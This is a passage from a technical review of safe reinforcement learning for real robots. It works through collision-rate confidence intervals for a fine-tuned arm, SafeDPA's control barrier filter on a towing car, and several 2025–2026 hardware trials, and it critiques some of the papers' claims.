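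According to the same appendix, FOSP "can learn with zero constraint violations". This claim may describe the example runs pictured beside it, but it conflicts with the 14 collisions recorded after fine-tuning.

### Four collisions in 20 tests

On two of the layouts, the fine-tuned arm had four collisions in 20 tests. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could be quite different. The standard exact method finds the two rates at which such a result becomes implausible. If p is the true rate, the chance of exactly k collisions is

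C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of 20. At p = 5.7%, the chance of four or more collisions is only 2.5%. At p = 43.7%, the chance of four or fewer is 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6% to 44%.

The test results are consistent with an arm that collides about once in 17 runs, the lower end of the interval, and with one that collides in nearly half its runs, the upper end. The upper end is also close to the 50% collision rate measured on the first layout before fine-tuning, which has its own wide interval. For that layout alone, the fall from ten collisions to four could plausibly be due to chance.

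If we treat the three layouts as a single test, the interval for the final rate narrows to about 13% to 36%, which rules out a rate of a few percent. But even 20 clean episodes out of 20 would have left rates of up to 14% possible, by the bound given earlier.

The interval also doesn't reflect severity, since a light touch and a long shove count equally in the table, although the cost used in training distinguishes them. The interval doesn't apply to other layouts either. Cao and colleagues call the task "quite preliminary" and report that results were unstable and sensitive to the learning rate. The arm did poorly when something blocked the camera's view, and they consider the method hard to apply to moving obstacles.

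### Adapting to dynamics without practising near the obstacle

FOSP's arm had to learn about new obstacles by moving among them, but a robot whose dynamics have changed can sometimes learn about the change somewhere safer. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) did this with a small remote-controlled car in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*. Their method, SafeDPA, trains in simulation instead of on logs from a real robot, so it is offline only in the broad sense.

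The car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle while an unknown load drags on it. In simulation, where the drag is known, SafeDPA trains an encoder that summarises it as a short code z, along with a dynamics model of the form

x′ = f(x, z) + g(x, z) · a

Here x is the car's position, heading and speed, and a is its action. The functions f and g can be complicated, but the predicted next state changes linearly with the action, which makes the safety check below easy to compute. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy that also receives z. Since nobody can measure the drag on the real car, another network learns to infer z from recent states and actions. This is a form of in-context adaptation, and it continues after deployment.

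The simulator still differs from the real car, so Xiao and colleagues use a small amount of real data to correct the dynamics model and the network that infers z, leaving the policy unchanged. They collected this data by having the car drive in circles on open ground, towing nothing. The dataset was 0.1% the size of the simulated one, or about 20,000 time steps, which is 17 minutes of driving at 20 steps per second. They call this few-shot in comparison with the simulated data. It is more data than the arm's 40 trajectories, but the car had no obstacles to hit while collecting it.

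On a set of real trajectories, the corrected model predicted future states about ten times as accurately as the uncorrected one, which overestimated how far the car would travel.

### How a control barrier function works

The corrected model feeds a safety filter based on a control barrier function, the kind of rule that AEGIS applies in continuous time. With h(x) as a function that is zero or positive in a set of safe states, the filter allows an action only if

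h(x′) ≥ (1 − η) · h(x)

with η between 0 and 1. The car may approach the boundary of the safe set, but it can use up only a fraction η of the remaining distance at each step.

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. The controller sets a speed a, in metres per second, every 0.05 seconds, so the model predicts h′ = h − 0.05a. With η = 0.1, the condition becomes a ≤ 2h. At 0.5 metres from the wall, the car may drive at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second, the filter substitutes 1, because it selects the permitted action closest to the policy's output. The car is then 0.45 metres from the wall and may drive at up to 0.9 metres per second. The distance shrinks by at most a tenth per step, so it never reaches zero.

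This relies on the model. Suppose the ground slopes slightly, and the car rolls one centimetre further at each step than the model predicts. Its distance then follows h′ = 0.9h − 0.01, and it hits the wall in under a second. A safety margin ε fixes this by requiring

predicted h′ ≥ (1 − η) · h + ε

With ε at 0.01, the true distance still shrinks by at most a tenth per step, but the car must drive more conservatively. Its speed is now limited to 0.8 metres per second at half a metre, and it must stop at ten centimetres.

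SafeDPA's theorem generalises this example. It states that a car that starts in the safe set stays there, provided ε exceeds the combined effect of all prediction errors. The errors in f, g and z must have known limits for every state, action and environment, and the true and learned dynamics must both change smoothly. (The theorem as printed subtracts ε, which would loosen the check. The filter adds it, as the argument requires.)

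Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating ε from the fine-tuning data, but acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to find for neural networks. In their experiment, the fine-tuning data came from a car towing nothing, so it contains no direct evidence about errors when the car drags a chair.

The filter must also have at least one permitted action to choose. The car in the example above could change its speed instantly, but a real car at three metres per second needs room to brake. If h measures only distance, the filter may intervene when no available action can satisfy the condition, so the barrier must also account for speed.

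### Results with the car

The researchers tested the car alone and while it dragged a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which appeared in the simulation or the fine-tuning data. The obstacle was in the same position as in simulation, and a motion capture system tracked the car. RMA-P, one of the comparison methods, similarly infers the drag from recent history, but it is trained with a collision penalty instead of using a filter. Each pair of results gives the share of runs that were safe, then the share that reached the goal.

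| Method | Car alone | With box | With chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 34% / 100% | 70% / 80% | 45% / 100% |
| RMA-P | 25% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 25% / 100% |

The real data raised the average safety rate across the three conditions from 50% to 88%. This strongly supports correcting the model before relying on a filter. The paper's abstract reports a 300% increase in the safety rate over the baselines, but the averages in the table are 33% for RMA-P and 88% with the real data, an increase of about 165%.

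The car was least safe when it towed nothing, the setup that most resembled its fine-tuning data. A quarter of those runs were unsafe, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed in practice. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each percentage. If it was 20, the 95% interval for the car's rate of unsafe runs would be about 9% to 49%, slightly wider than the Franka arm's.

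SafeDPA suits cases where the obstacles' locations are known but how the robot will move is not. FOSP's arm moved predictably but faced an obstacle of a new shape. Data from moving in open space, such as driving in circles, would have contained no information about that obstacle.

### Hardware trials in 2025 and 2026

Few recent hardware trials report safety violations during adaptation. Robots now often practise on real hardware, as in RL-100, but papers usually report success and speed. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) covers more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. Its main findings are about stable improvement, which it attributes partly to keeping old data and updating the policy less often than the critic. Stable training may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't impose a limit on safety violations.

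Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, came closer to measuring safety by counting failures that need a person to step in, such as breaking a fragile object or knocking it out of reach. A Franka arm practised three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall and pushing while avoiding a moving obstacle. Before practice, they trained a world model on demonstrations of the task and of failures, and a recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping from near-failures. As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high, but here the prediction covers only the next few steps.

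Their method cut these failures by an average of 73.1% during training on the real arm, compared with fine-tuning without the safeguard, and raised performance by 11.3%. The percentage doesn't show how many failures remained. Unlike Cao and colleagues' trial, this one was mainly meant to improve a demonstrated skill. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed during practice because there is too little failure data to retrain the recovery policy safely. As a result, neither could learn about an unfamiliar obstacle.

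*SLowRL* (2026) combines a recovery policy with much smaller updates. It fine-tunes a simulation-trained policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, for jumping and trotting. Low-rank adaptation freezes each matrix of weights W and learns a correction:

W + B · A

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but a rank-1 correction has only 512. *SLowRL* found that rank 1 was enough to recover the policy's simulation performance. It reports near-zero safety violations and 46.5% less fine-tuning time than standard training. Training fewer weights makes sense when data is scarce, but a rank-1 correction may be too limited when the robot needs an entirely new movement.

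A trial with an air hockey robot shows that fine-tuning on safe data is not enough to ensure safe behavior. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned Octo, a pretrained robot model, on an expert's play and tested successive versions on the physical robot. Constraint violations increased with further training, even though the expert demonstrations were safe. When an added layer converted each proposed motion into one that respected the constraints, the robot complied at every stage. Engineers could write these constraints down in advance. In a related air hockey experiment, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) used 500 expert trajectories and 50,000 gradient steps, so the fine-tuning was neither few-shot nor based on the robot's own exploration.

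The strongest guarantee in this group comes from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained on logs or in a simulator. A second policy explores, and the cautious one takes over whenever

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≥ c

Q_c estimates the cost if the robot takes action a and then follows the cautious policy. (Later costs count for less, which the formula above leaves out.) CAPS makes nearly the same check, but SOOPER adds a penalty wherever its dynamics model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has used 4, and the cautious policy would add 3. The robot may explore if the uncertainty penalty is 2, for a total of 9, but not if it is 4, for a total of 11. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the robot can explore more.

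Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning, and they report that safe learning also worked on hardware. The penalty in the proof shows how far apart theory and practice can be. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine state variables, motion noise of 0.1, and the proof's other constants set to 1, the penalty is about 4,000 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of only 0.001 therefore adds 4 to the estimated cost of a step whose cost can't exceed 1.

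The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe in the real environment from the start. The Franka arm's pretrained policy would not meet this assumption, because it caused collisions on the new layouts. A policy that stopped the arm might meet it, and the arm could then explore outwards. No one has yet published that experiment for an arm that starts with only 200 logged movements.
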